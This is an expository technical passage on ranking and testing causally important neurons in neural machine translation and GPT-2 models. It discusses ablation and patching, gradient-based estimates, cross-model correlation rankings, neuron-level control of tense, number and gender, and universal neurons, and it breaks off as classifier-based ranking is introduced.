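# Efficient search for causally important neurons in neural machine translation models

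## Why neurons are ranked before they are tested

A neural machine translation (NMT) model is a neural network that translates sentences from one language into another. Each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, and each number is the activation of one neuron. Even a small model has thousands of neurons. Researchers want to know which of them matter for a given behaviour, such as getting the tense of a verb right or choosing between two senses of a noun.

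Testing every neuron in a large model takes too long, because each one must be disabled separately and the model rerun on a test set to measure how much worse its output gets. Researchers therefore first give every neuron a score that is quick to compute, rank the neurons by that score, and test only those at the top. This finds the important neurons only if the score ranks them near the top.

### Where the neurons sit

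Most purpose-built translation models have an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the source sentence into vectors. The decoder generates the target sentence one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, using those vectors and the tokens it has already generated.

Early encoders compressed the whole sentence into a single fixed-length vector for the decoder. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this vector was a bottleneck, and let the decoder search the source sentence for each target word. *Linguistic Input Features Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2016) summarises their design, in which one recurrent network reads the source from left to right and another reads it from right to left. The two hidden vectors at each word are joined to represent that word in its context. The decoder predicts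 the next word from its own hidden state, the previous target word, and a weighted sum of these joined vectors.

In a recurrent network a neuron is one component of the hidden vector. The usual variety is the LSTM (long short-term memory) network, in which each neuron has a private memory cell C. At word t the cell and the neuron's activation h follow two rules:

Cₜ = fₜ × Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ

hₜ = oₜ × tanh(Cₜ)

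Here g is a candidate for the new content, and f, i and o are gates with values between 0 and 1. The gate f sets how much of the old content stays, i sets how much of the candidate is added, and o sets how much of the cell shows in the activation. With f near 1 and i near 0, a neuron can hold one value across many words. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) studied models of this kind with 500 neurons in each layer. Each neuron takes a new activation at every word.

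Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, did away with recurrence. Their Transformer has six encoder layers and six decoder layers. Within a layer, attention heads move information between word positions, and then a feed-forward network processes each position separately. That network widens a vector x of 512 numbers to 2,048, replaces the negative ones with zero, and narrows the result back to 512:

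FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b)W₂ + c

The 2,048 numbers in the middle are the feed-forward neurons, and in a Transformer "neuron" will mean one of these unless the text says otherwise. (Usage varies. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, apply the word to any single dimension of any component's output, so neuron counts from different papers don't always compare.)

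The formula has a second form that makes interventions easier to picture. Each neuron i has a column of W₁, its key kᵢ, which decides when it activates, and a row of W₂, its value vᵢ, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation aᵢ. So

FFN(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₂₀₄₈v₂₀₄₈ + c

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes the layer as this sum. The names "key" and "value" come from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which conjectures that each key matches a pattern in the text and each value favours the tokens likely to come next. The sum holds whether or not the conjecture is true of a given neuron. Changing one activation from a to a′ shifts the layer's output by (a′ − a)v and leaves the other 2,047 terms unchanged.

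General-purpose language models can also translate, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the decoder-only Transformer as their predominant design. It has a single stack of layers and no separate encoder. The prompt contains an instruction, the source sentence and sometimes a few worked examples, and the model continues the text with a translation. Many of these models add a gate to the feed-forward layer, which makes a neuron's activation the product of two terms, but the activation is still a single number. In a decoder-only model, the same neurons act on the instruction, the source sentence and the unfinished translation, whereas an encoder neuron in an encoder-decoder model acts only on source text.

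### Interventions, and what they measure

An intervention replaces a neuron's activation while the model runs, and all later computations that depend on the neuron use the new value. Four kinds of replacement are common. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over some body of text. Resampling uses the neuron's value on another, randomly chosen input, while patching uses its value on one contrasting input that the experimenter chooses.

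The choice of replacement activation can change which neurons come out as important. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that 0 has no inherent meaning as an activation, so if a neuron's activation is normally far from 0, zero ablation gives the later layers an input unlike those they received in training. This objection has less force for a feed-forward neuron in the 2017 Transformer, which outputs exactly 0 whenever its input is negative. They also describe a trade-off between constant replacements and patching. A constant replacement detects any neuron that influences the output, whether or not it is relevant to the behavior being studied. For example, ablating a neuron that detects the word "dog" may make "is" less likely, but the neuron reveals nothing general about how a model makes verbs agree with subjects. Patching "The key" with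 activations from "The keys" isolates grammatical number but misses whatever the two inputs have in common.

Direction matters as well. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, runs the model on the altered input and patches in one activation from the clean run, which tests whether that activation is enough to bring the right answer back. Writing an altered activation into the clean run tests whether the right answer breaks without the original. Nanda regards the first as much stronger evidence. Most neuron studies do the second, and so does the definition of a causal effect here:

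causal effect = m(clean run) − m(changed run)

where m is a metric of the experimenter's choosing. A positive effect means that the neuron was helping. A negative one means that the metric improved without it.

The traditional metric for translation is BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on the word sequences that the output shares with a reference translation. Vaswani and colleagues' best model scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German test, more than two points above the previous best. BLEU is coarse because it covers the whole output. The probability that the model gives to one particular token is a finer metric, and the logit margin is finer still. A logit is a token's raw score before the model turns its scores into probabilities, and the margin is the logit of a right word minus that of a wrong one. If a model is translating "the bank of the river" into German, the margin between "Ufer"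 (riverbank) and "Bank" (the financial kind) shows directly which sense the model favors. Nanda likes this metric because anything that raises both words' logits equally cancels out, such as the effect of the model's detecting that a noun comes next.

### A full sweep on a small model

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) ablated every neuron in a model small enough to allow it, an LSTM language model (not a translation model) with two layers of 650 neurons. They set each of the 1,300 neurons to zero in turn and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb form in sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy", where a singular noun stands between a plural subject and its verb. Each condition had 600 sentences.

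Setting neuron 776 to zero reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 48.0%, about what guessing would give, on sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun between it and the verb. Setting neuron 988 to zero reduced accuracy from 87.2% to 54.2% on sentences with a singular subject and a plural noun in between, such as "the boy near the cars greets the guy". No other neuron consistently had an effect this large on the hard sentences.

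By contrast, when the verb directly followed its subject, as in the easy sentences, no single ablation did any real harm. On a test set of mixed natural sentences, removing neuron 776 lowered the score from 93.9% to 75.3%, while removing neuron 988 lowered it by less than ten points. A researcher who tested only the natural sentences would have clearly identified just one of the two neurons. So even a full sweep finds only the neurons that matter for its metric and test sentences.

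### Encoding is not use

Looking for neurons whose activation goes up and down with grammatical number is not enough, because a neuron can follow a property closely without affecting the output. Its value vector may point in a direction that no later layer responds to, or the neuron may be following something else that happens to accompany the property in the test data.

Lakretz and colleagues give an example of the latter. They excluded the two neurons they had singled out and trained a linear classifier to read the subject's number from all the others. It succeeded for a few words, but its prediction flipped at the second noun because the remaining neurons were encoding the number of the last noun, whatever its role. When the subject is the last noun before the verb, such neurons correlate with subject number. They probably help in those sentences, sharing the work so that removing any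 one of them has little effect. But they cannot explain how the model gets "the boys near the car greet" right.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compares models trained on tasks that required a given property (tense, subject number or object number) with models trained on tasks that did not. Classifiers recovered the property about equally well from both kinds of model, so good classifier accuracy is weak evidence that a model uses the property. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) extends this warning to rankings of single neurons, because the information that neurons encode is not the same as the information that the model uses.

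A similar dispute arose in image recognition. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that a unit's selectivity, or how much more it responds to one class of image than to others, is a poor predictor of how much the network's performance depends on it. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) argues in response that overall accuracy is the wrong measure, because removing one unit can badly damage recognition of a particular class while barely changing the average. Selectivity predicts that kind of damage reasonably well. The two findings are compatible because they use different metrics. The same should be true in translation, where removing a neuron that controls verb tense might barely change the BLEU score.

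### What a full sweep costs

As a hypothetical example, a Transformer with 12 layers of 2,048 neurons each, the size of Vaswani and colleagues' base model, has 24,576 neurons. Exhaustive ablation on 1,000 test sentences would need one forward pass (one run of the model from input to output) per neuron per sentence, or about 24.6 million passes.

Now suppose we first rank the neurons using gradients, by a method derived in the next few paragraphs. Each sentence needs one or two forward passes and one backward pass, which Nanda estimates takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass. For 1,000 sentences, that is equivalent to at most 4,000 forward passes. Real interventions on the top 200 neurons add 200,000. The total is about 204,000, some 120 times less than the full sweep. Nearly all of these passes are for the interventions, so the total depends mainly on how many neurons are shortlisted.

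Running 24.6 million passes is feasible, though inconvenient, for a model of this size. Larger models have more neurons and each pass requires more computation, as Mueller and colleagues note, so the two increases multiply. Testing neurons separately at each token position increases the number of passes further. GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers and, by Nanda's way of counting, 307,200 neurons. Patching each neuron separately at each position of a 100-token prompt would take about 30.7 million passes for that one prompt.

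Testing neurons with BLEU adds computation. A Transformer can score a fixed target sentence in a single pass because it can compute the probability of every token at once. To compute BLEU, however, the model must first generate a translation, which requires running the decoder again for every token.

So far, this section has considered neurons one at a time. But several neurons can share a function, as the easy sentences above suggest, and then only ablating them together will reveal it. The illustrative model has about 302 million pairs of neurons and 2 to the power 24,576 possible subsets, a number with more than 7,000 digits. Sajjad and colleagues describe the search over all combinations as NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm whose running time stays manageable as the number of neurons grows. Any claim about the best set of neurons in a real model therefore relies on some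 shortcut.

### Estimating a drop without making it

The gradient shortcut is a piece of first-year calculus. Hold the sentence fixed and let one activation vary, so that the metric m becomes a function of that one number. Near the clean value a, a straight line approximates the function:

m(a′) ≈ m(a) + (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

The derivative ∂m/∂a, the gradient, is the slope of the metric at the clean activation. The causal effect is m(a) − m(a′), so rearranging gives the first-order estimate:

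drop ≈ (a − a′) × ∂m/∂a

Suppose a neuron's clean activation is 2, its replacement is 0.5 and the gradient is 0.3. The estimated drop in the metric is (2 − 0.5) × 0.3 = 0.45. If the metric is a logit margin that started at 1.2, the estimated margin after the replacement is 0.75, which would leave the right word ahead.

For zero ablation, a′ = 0, so the estimate simplifies to activation times gradient. The same neuron would score 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. This version is also used in pruning, which removes unneeded parts of a network to make it faster. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) uses it to decide which parts of an image network to remove, and *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) derives it the same way, with the network's loss (its training error) in place of m. Both drop the sign, because in pruning a large effect in either direction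 is a reason to keep the unit. The sign is worth keeping in a study of what helps a translation.

The estimate takes little compute because one backward pass yields the gradient for every neuron in the model. Backpropagation, the procedure that trains neural networks, starts from the metric and works back through the layers with the chain rule, computing how the metric responds to each activation. Normally the purpose is to adjust the weights. Here the experimenter keeps the gradients of the activations instead, then computes each neuron's score with one subtraction and one multiplication.

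For a feed-forward neuron the chain rule also shows what the score is sensitive to. If y is the output of the layer, then

∂m/∂a = v · ∂m/∂y

so the gradient is large only if the neuron's value vector v points in a direction that matters to the metric. A neuron that faithfully tracks plural subjects, but writes to a direction that nothing downstream responds to, has a gradient near zero and drops down the list. This is exactly the neuron that a correlation would have promoted.

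A neuron has one activation per word position, so for an intervention at every position, one sums the estimates over positions. Across sentences, one should average the products rather than multiply the averages, because activation and gradient may rise and fall together. Nanda's version takes the gradient in the altered run because the patch takes place there. BLEU has no useful gradient because it counts matches between whole words, and a tiny change in an activation usually changes no word. A study can rank neurons by the gradient of a probability and verify the ranking in BLEU, but the ranking then predicts a somewhat different quantity from the one the verification measures.

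The estimate is still a linear approximation, so it is inaccurate where the metric is nonlinear between a and a′. Mueller and colleagues therefore class gradient scores as fast approximations to causal analysis, not as causal evidence in their own right.

### From ranking to verification

Neurons can be ranked using activation statistics, trained classifiers, or gradients. Activation statistics score a neuron by how large or variable its activation is over a body of text, how much it differs between two kinds of sentence, or how closely it matches that of a neuron in another model. Classifiers are trained to predict a labelled property, such as tense, from the activations, and a neuron's score is the weight the classifier gives it. Gradients score a neuron by its estimated effect on the metric. Only gradients take the model's output into account, which is a reason to expect better rankings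 from them, though not a guarantee. The other two methods can be useful when there is no single output token to differentiate.

Whatever the source, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Fix the metric, the test sentences and the type of intervention.
2. Score every neuron and put them in order.
3. Intervene for real on the shortlist, one neuron at a time or in growing groups, and record the causal effects.
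4. Make the same intervention on randomly chosen neurons, preferably the same number from the same layers.

The fourth step is the random control. Zeroing any 200 neurons might harm a translation, so the damage from zeroing the shortlist is hard to interpret without knowing the damage from zeroing 200 neurons chosen at random.

Nanda recommends gradient scores as a heuristic search whose top results the experimenter then checks by actual patching, and adds that false negatives matter far more here than false positives. An unimportant neuron on the shortlist wastes a few passes before patching rules it out, whereas an important neuron ranked 5,000th is never tested, and nothing in the results shows that it was missed.

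Random controls are unlikely to reveal important neurons that the ranking missed. Suppose the ranking in the illustrative model missed 50 important neurons among the 24,376 below the shortlist. A random sample of 200 from those 24,376 would contain 0.4 of them on average, and about two times in three it would contain none. A shortlist can therefore pass every check in the procedure even when the ranking has missed a large share of the important neurons. The only sure way to find out is to run the full sweep that the ranking was meant to replace, at least once, on a model small enough to make it practical.

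## Neurons that recur across separately trained translation models

Drawing on work on image networks, Bau and colleagues hypothesized that separately trained translation models learn similar properties of language, so similar important neurons should emerge in each. A neuron's counterpart in another model could have a different number, because training starts from random weights and any neuron in the layer can take on a given role. If so, a researcher could shortlist important neurons by looking for those that recur across models, without measuring any model's output.

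The argument for this is reasonable. Random starting weights leave accidental features in a trained network that are unlikely to appear in another, whereas training pushes every network towards whatever reduces its errors. A neuron with a close match in another model is therefore more likely to be useful. But a pattern can also recur because it is easy to learn, whether or not the decoder needs it. A model may also depend heavily on one neuron for something that other models spread over dozens, and that neuron gets a low rank because it has no close match. Only interventions can show how often either problem occurs.

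### Eighteen encoders for the same English text

Bau and colleagues trained 18 models on the United Nations parallel corpus. Fifteen translate from English, three each into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. The other three are auto-encoders, which learn to reproduce the English sentence they receive. The three models for each target language were trained on different parts of the corpus, each containing 500,000 sentences. All 18 are two-layer LSTMs with attention, and they build each word's input vector from its letters.

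The ranking covers the encoder's top layer, which has 500 neurons in each model and produces the vectors that the decoder uses. All 18 models translate from English, so the same test sentences can go through every encoder. Each neuron then has a list of activations, one for each word of the test text, and the lists line up word for word across models, even if one translates into Arabic and another into Chinese.

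### Four ways to score a match

The basic measure of similarity is the Pearson correlation. For two lists of activations x and y, with means x̄ and ȳ and standard deviations σₓ and σᵧ,

ρ(x, y) = average of (x − x̄)(y − ȳ), divided by σₓσᵧ

The correlation is 1 if the two neurons' activations rise and fall in exact proportion, −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises, and 0 if they have no linear relation. Bau and colleagues ignore the sign, which makes sense for an LSTM because reversing the sign of a neuron's activation doesn't change the output if the weights that act on it change sign too. Whether a tense neuron is positive for the past or for the present is therefore due to chance.

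Two of their four scores use these correlations directly. For neuron i of a given model:

MaxCorr(i) = the largest |ρ(xᵢ, xⱼ)| over all neurons j in all other models

MinCorr(i) = the smallest, over the other models, of the largest |ρ(xᵢ, xⱼ)| within each model

MaxCorr needs one good match anywhere, while MinCorr needs a fairly good match in every other model. Suppose there are three models, A, B and C, and we want to rank neurons P and Q of model A. To keep the example small, B and C have three neurons each. The correlations are:

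| | B1 | B2 | B3 | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.10 | −0.90 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Q | 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.15 | −0.70 |

Neuron P's best match has strength 0.90 in model B and 0.30 in model C, so its MaxCorr is 0.90 and its MinCorr is 0.30. Neuron Q's best matches have strengths 0.60 and 0.70, so its MaxCorr is 0.70 and its MinCorr is 0.60. MaxCorr therefore ranks P above Q, and MinCorr reverses that order.

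Both scores compare neurons one to one, so they miss a neuron whose information is present in another model but divided among several neurons. The third score, LinReg, allows for this by using linear regression to predict the neuron from all 500 activations of another model at once:

LinReg(i) = average of (xᵢ − w·x′ − b)²

Here x′ is the other model's activation vector, and the regression chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimize the error. Neurons with lower error rank higher. If a neuron always equals the sum of two uncorrelated neurons with equal variance in another model, its correlation with each of them is only 0.71, but the regression predicts it perfectly.

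The fourth score, SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis), doesn't rank neurons at all. It ranks directions, which are weighted sums of neurons. It first reduces each model's activations to the fewest dimensions that keep 99% of their variance. For each pair of models, it then finds the weighted sum in one and the weighted sum in the other that correlate most strongly:

ρ₁ = the largest possible ρ(u·x, w·x′) over all weights u and w

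The next pair of directions has the highest correlation among those uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. SVCCA can therefore find information that no single neuron carries, but its top-ranked directions don't correspond to individual neurons that one could switch off.

### The price of the other models

Once the models are trained, ranking their neurons takes little computation. All 18 encoders process the test text once. Scoring the 500 neurons of one model by MaxCorr then takes 500 × 17 × 500 = 4.25 million correlations, which a few matrix multiplications can compute. The method needs no interventions, gradients, or labels for properties such as tense.

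Most of the method's computation goes into training the other models. Ablating each of the same 500 neurons on 1,000 test sentences would take 500,000 translations. A single pass through 500,000 training sentences takes about as much computation as 1.5 million forward passes, counting a backward pass as two forward passes, and training usually repeats this many times. Training even one extra model is therefore likely to take more computation than ablating every neuron, and Bau and colleagues compared each model with 17 others. For a layer of this size, the method saves computation only if the other models already exist.

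Researchers often have several models to compare because they routinely train versions with different settings or random seeds. An alternative that requires only one training run is to compare its checkpoints, the copies of the model normally saved at successive stages. Bau and colleagues correlated the last checkpoint with earlier ones from the same run. For an English–Spanish model, 8 of the top 10 neurons and 34 of the top 50 were the same as in the ranking based on separate models. For an English–Arabic model, 7 of the top 10 and 33 of the top 50 were the same. Two random selections of 50 neurons from 500 would share five on average.

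I would have expected less overlap, since a neuron can resemble an earlier version of itself just because training stopped changing it. The agreement suggests that neurons that settle early also tend to be learned by other models. It means the ranking takes almost no extra compute, though about a third of the top 50 neurons change.

### Erasing neurons from the top and the bottom

To test the rankings, Bau and colleagues zeroed growing numbers of neurons, starting from either the top or the bottom of a list, and measured BLEU. They zeroed the neurons at every source word after the encoder had finished and before the decoder started. The test therefore measures how losing those activations affects the decoder, but leaves out any help they gave the encoder in computing activations at the next word.

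In the English–Spanish model, zeroing the top 50 neurons ranked by MaxCorr, MinCorr or LinReg lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, compared with 2 to 3 points for the bottom 50. With SVCCA, removing five directions lowered BLEU by about 15 points. In other language pairs, removing the top-ranked units also did more damage than removing the bottom-ranked ones.

These large differences show that the rankings put groups of neurons in roughly the right order, but not that any particular neuron in the top 50 matters. A loss of 15 to 20 points averages 0.3 to 0.4 points per neuron, but five neurons could cause all of it while the other 45 contribute nothing.

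The three neuron rankings give a concrete reason for this concern. In the English–Spanish model, the MaxCorr and MinCorr lists share only seven of their top 20 neurons, yet erasing neurons from either list does similar damage. Many neurons may each matter a little, so that erasing different sets of 50 is about equally harmful. Alternatively, most of the damage may come from erasing a few neurons common to all the lists. Neurons 464, 342 and 260 are in the top five of all three rankings. Zeroing those three one at a time would help distinguish between these explanations, but Bau and colleagues report only group results.

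They also didn't erase 50 random neurons, which would have been a stronger control than the bottom of the list, because the neurons there may be unusually harmless. If erasing a random 50 lowered the score by 3 points, the top of the ranking would be special, but if it lowered the score by 12, the ranking would mainly be good at finding neurons that the model can do without. Erasing neurons at either end of the list also reveals little about the 400 in between, where an important neuron without a close match would probably be. With 500 neurons in the layer, a full sweep was feasible and would have settled this, but the paper doesn't include one.

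Removing an SVCCA direction alters many neurons at once, so removing five directions is not comparable to removing five neurons. The SVCCA result still shows that the models share a small amount of information on which translation depends heavily, and that this information doesn't correspond neatly to single neurons.

### What the highly ranked neurons track

Bau and colleagues looked at heatmaps of the top neurons' activations on test sentences and checked their impressions with simple statistics. One was the share of variance in a neuron's activations explained by the word's position in the sentence or by the word itself. For labelled properties such as plural nouns, they fitted a bell curve to the neuron's activations for each class and assigned each word to the more likely class. They usually scored these assignments by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the neuron's activations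 identify most words with the property and wrongly flag few others.

Some of the top 20 neurons by MaxCorr in the English–Spanish model were:

| Neuron | Rank | What its activation follows | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 464 | 1 | position in the sentence | position accounts for 92% of variance |
| 260 | 3 | conjunctions such as "and" and "or" | the word accounts for 94% of variance |
| 221 | 9 | beginnings and interiors of noun phrases | 78% accuracy |
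| 120 | 13 | plural nouns | F1 of 0.85 |
| 269 | 14 | gender of the Spanish noun | the word accounts for 80% of variance |
| 232 | 15 | text inside parentheses, quotes or brackets | F1 of 0.66 |
| 210 | 18 | dates | F1 of 0.36 |

Neuron 269 in the encoder apparently represents the grammatical gender of a noun's Spanish translation, which the decoder will need. English nouns such as "islands" and "states" have no grammatical gender, but the neuron is strongly positive for "islands", "activities" and "measures", whose Spanish translations are feminine, and strongly negative for "states", "principles" and "aspects", whose translations are masculine.

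The four scores rank different kinds of neuron highly. Thirteen of the top 20 neurons by MinCorr track position, compared with four by MaxCorr. LinReg and SVCCA find more neurons and directions that depend on word identity. Bau and colleagues infer that word identity is spread over many neurons, while position is simple enough for a few neurons to represent similarly in every model. The auto-encoders may also contribute to the MinCorr result, because MinCorr, as defined, depends on a neuron's worst match among all the other models. A model that only copies English needs little information about the gender of Spanish nouns, but it still has to keep the words in order.

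In 10 of the 15 translation models, the neuron that best detects text inside parentheses is among the top 20 by MaxCorr. MinCorr never ranks the best parentheses neuron higher than 35th. Often only one neuron in a model detects parentheses well. In the English–Spanish model above, for example, the second-best neuron has an F1 of only 0.23. One English–French model is an exception, since its best detector has an F1 of only 0.35 and ranks 228th by MaxCorr. In the preprint, Bau and colleagues name a different neuron as the best detector in that model, which is consistent with the model having no clear parentheses neuron.

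Noun phrases are harder to track than brackets because no symbols mark where they begin and end. Even so, every translation model had a neuron whose activation could be used to label words as beginning, inside or outside a noun phrase with 64% to 78% accuracy. Most of these neurons ranked in the top 50 by MaxCorr, but two ranked 160th and 187th.

The most surprising neuron responds to numbers at the start of a sentence, but not to numbers elsewhere or to other words at the start. UN resolutions consist largely of numbered paragraphs, and the neuron seems to detect the opening of a list item. An advantage of ranking neurons without labels is that it can find features like this one, which researchers would be unlikely to label in a corpus. The catalogue also depends partly on the UN's style of writing, and a model trained on film subtitles might have no such neuron.

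The results for tense support the hypothesis but also show a weakness in the rankings. One neuron in an English–Arabic model is positive for present-tense verbs such as "recognizes" and negative for past-tense verbs such as "published". It is also negative for the irregular "held", so it isn't just detecting "-ed", but it is weakly positive for plural nouns such as "videos", presumably because of the final "s". Bau and colleagues found its closest match in each of the other models. In 7 of the other 14 translation models, that match was the best single predictor of tense, and in 13 it was among the top ten.

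The correlations were lower, between 0.18 and 0.51 in absolute value, for the models translating English into Chinese, which doesn't usually mark tense on the verb. They were mostly lower still for the auto-encoders, where two of the three matches couldn't predict tense at all. Bau and colleagues conclude that tense emerges in models that translate but not in models that copy. The third auto-encoder weakens this conclusion somewhat, since its match had an F1 of 0.51 and was the best tense predictor in that model.

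But in the English–Spanish model whose top neurons appear in the table, the best tense predictor is neuron 114, which a researcher who tested only the top 20 neurons by MaxCorr, MinCorr or LinReg would have missed. The rankings may still be right, because a tense neuron may have little effect on BLEU, but a ranking for general importance can be a poor guide to a specific behavior.

### Changing tense, number and gender

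Bau and colleagues also tried to control translations by changing individual neurons, partly because of gender bias. Turkish uses one pronoun for "he" and "she", and Google Translate at the time used "he" when translating a Turkish sentence about a doctor and "she" for one about a nurse. If a neuron determined gender, a user who knew the correct gender could set the neuron to produce it.

The procedure starts with software that labels words for the property in question, say tense, and matches each source word to its translation. For every encoder neuron, the researchers then measure how well its activation at the source word predicts the tense of the translated word. They take the best predictors, overwrite their activations at the chosen word, and check whether the new translation has the desired tense. The value they write in is

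α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

where μ₁ is the neuron's average for the original tense, μ₂ is its average for the desired tense, and β is a number that the experimenter varies. Suppose a neuron averages −0.4 for the past and 0.5 for the present. To turn past into present, β = −1 gives α = 0.5, the ordinary value for the present. With β = −2, α is 1.4, well beyond it.

In an English–Spanish model the best results were:

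| Change | Neurons changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

Changing one neuron nearly always removed the original tense but produced the desired tense less reliably, so the success rates understate its effect. Of 1,225 past-tense verbs, only 85 (about 7%) still had a purely past-tense translation after the change. Another 820 became present, and most of the rest were matched to a word with no tense. In the other direction, 256 of 3,235 present-tense verbs stayed present. BLEU fell by about 2 points at the setting with the best success rate.

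Changing more than five neurons didn't improve the results for number or gender, and Bau and colleagues suspect that both properties are spread more widely than tense. Spanish itself may also make gender harder to change. A Spanish verb can change tense and remain the same verb, but a noun such as "cuestiones" (questions) is feminine, and a masculine translation requires a different noun. In one of their examples, the translation did change to a masculine noun, "temas" (topics). Changing number doesn't require a different noun. When they changed a number neuron at "parties" in "the interested parties", the translation went from "las partes interesadas" to "la parte interesada", with the article and adjective changing to match.

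To change the tense of one sentence, Bau and colleagues set the neuron to 10 for Arabic, −20 for French and −50 for Chinese. An LSTM neuron's activation is the product of a gate and a tanh, so it always lies between −1 and 1, and the model could never produce these values itself. The examples show that the decoder responds to the neuron, but they are weak evidence about how the model normally chooses a tense. The Spanish example is more convincing, since setting the neuron to 0 was enough to turn "apoyó" (supported) into "apoya" (supports). The researchers acknowledge that they picked these examples by hand. They give no success rate for a randomly chosen neuron pushed equally far, which would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the word at all.

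A supervised predictor chose the neurons for this experiment, using labels for tense, number and gender. The correlation rankings played no part in the choice. Dalvi and others in the same group later developed ranking by trained classifiers into a separate method. The experiment shows that single neurons can have a specific causal effect on a translation, but it doesn't support MaxCorr. That would require starting from neurons near the top of the MaxCorr list, such as the plural neuron 120 or the gender neuron 269, and comparing them with neurons further down.

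### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Bau and colleagues left Transformers to future work. Later researchers applied their idea to Transformer language models rather than translation models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed in their random starting weights. They recorded every feed-forward neuron's activation on 100 million tokens of text and looked for each neuron's best match in each of the other four models.

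They also added a baseline that the translation study lacked. With tens of thousands of candidates, even an unremarkable neuron may find a fairly good match. Gurnee and colleagues therefore replaced the neurons in each layer of the other model with random mixtures of those neurons and searched for the best match again. If single neurons had no special role, the mixtures should match just as well. The score is the difference, averaged over the other models:

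excess correlation = average of (best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures)

Unlike Bau and colleagues, they keep the sign of the correlation. This suits a Transformer because its activation function treats positive and negative inputs differently, so a neuron and a sign-flipped copy of it are not interchangeable.

By this measure, few neurons recur. In the medium-sized GPT-2, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5, a cutoff the researchers admit is arbitrary. In the small version, the share was 4.16%. Using the maximum rather than the minimum correlation across models also made much less difference here than in the translation models. On average, the correlation between a neuron and its best match was only 0.049 higher in the most similar model than in the least similar one. These models differed only in their random seed, whereas Bau and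 colleagues compared models with different training data and target languages.

Some of the recurring neurons resemble those in the translation encoders. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to a token's absolute position or to individual letters, one that activates when the previous token contains a comma, and one for medical text. Most are inactive on most tokens but occasionally very active. The neurons also have large weights, which Gurnee and colleagues take as a sign that they are important because training penalized large weights, but this evidence is indirect.

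Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tested importance by ablation. They used five small GPT-2 models at three stages of training and counted a neuron as universal if its excess correlation with another model was above 0.5. The share of universal neurons grew as training went on:

| Training steps | Cutoff 0.5 | Cutoff 0.4 | Cutoff 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4.74% | 9.58% | 2.00% |
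| 200,000 | 5.56% | 10.99% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 5.71% | 11.33% | 2.41% |

More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one stage were still universal at a later one, rising to more than 90% in the last two layers. This fits the checkpoint result in the translation models, where comparing stages of one training run identified many of the same neurons as comparing separate models.

For the ablation, Nandan and colleagues set all the universal neurons to zero and measured how far the model's predictions moved. Their main measure was the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of the next token before and after the change:

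KL = average over tokens of Σ P log(P / Q)

P is the original probability of each possible next token, Q is its probability after the ablation, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The result is 0 if the ablation doesn't change the probabilities. Zeroing the universal neurons shifted the predictions substantially and raised the model's loss, while zeroing all the non-universal neurons caused what the researchers describe as minimal change. This difference appeared at all three cutoffs.

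When Nandan and colleagues ablated neurons in one layer at a time, ablating universal neurons did more damage than ablating non-universal neurons in the same layer. Layer therefore doesn't fully explain the effect of universal neurons, although those in the first layer had by far the largest effect.

Unlike the erasure experiment in translation models, this comparison tests whether the ranking missed many important neurons, at least for general prediction. At the 0.5 cutoff, the non-universal group contains about 94% of the feed-forward neurons. Any important neurons the ranking missed would be in this group, so if there were many, zeroing the whole group should do serious harm unless their effects happened to cancel. The test takes little compute because it requires only a single ablation.

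The result is strong enough to need independent replication. Taken literally, it means a small GPT-2 predicts text almost as well with some 94% of its feed-forward neurons switched off. That is hard to reconcile with the activations Gurnee and colleagues measured. Universal neurons are active less often than the rest, so zeroing the others should change much more of each layer's output on a typical token. Repeating the experiment with mean ablation would show how much of the difference comes from setting activations to zero. Even if the result holds, it concerns average performance on general text, and a neuron that affects only the tense of a verb could still be among the 94%.

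## Neurons ranked by a linguistic classifier, and whether the model uses them

A researcher interested in tense can search for tense neurons directly, by labelling the words of a corpus and finding the neurons whose activations best predict the labels. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, do this with a linear classifier and call the method Linguistic Correlation Analysis. The classifier learns a weight for every neuron, and the sizes of the weights rank the neurons. (Researchers often call such a classifier a probe.)

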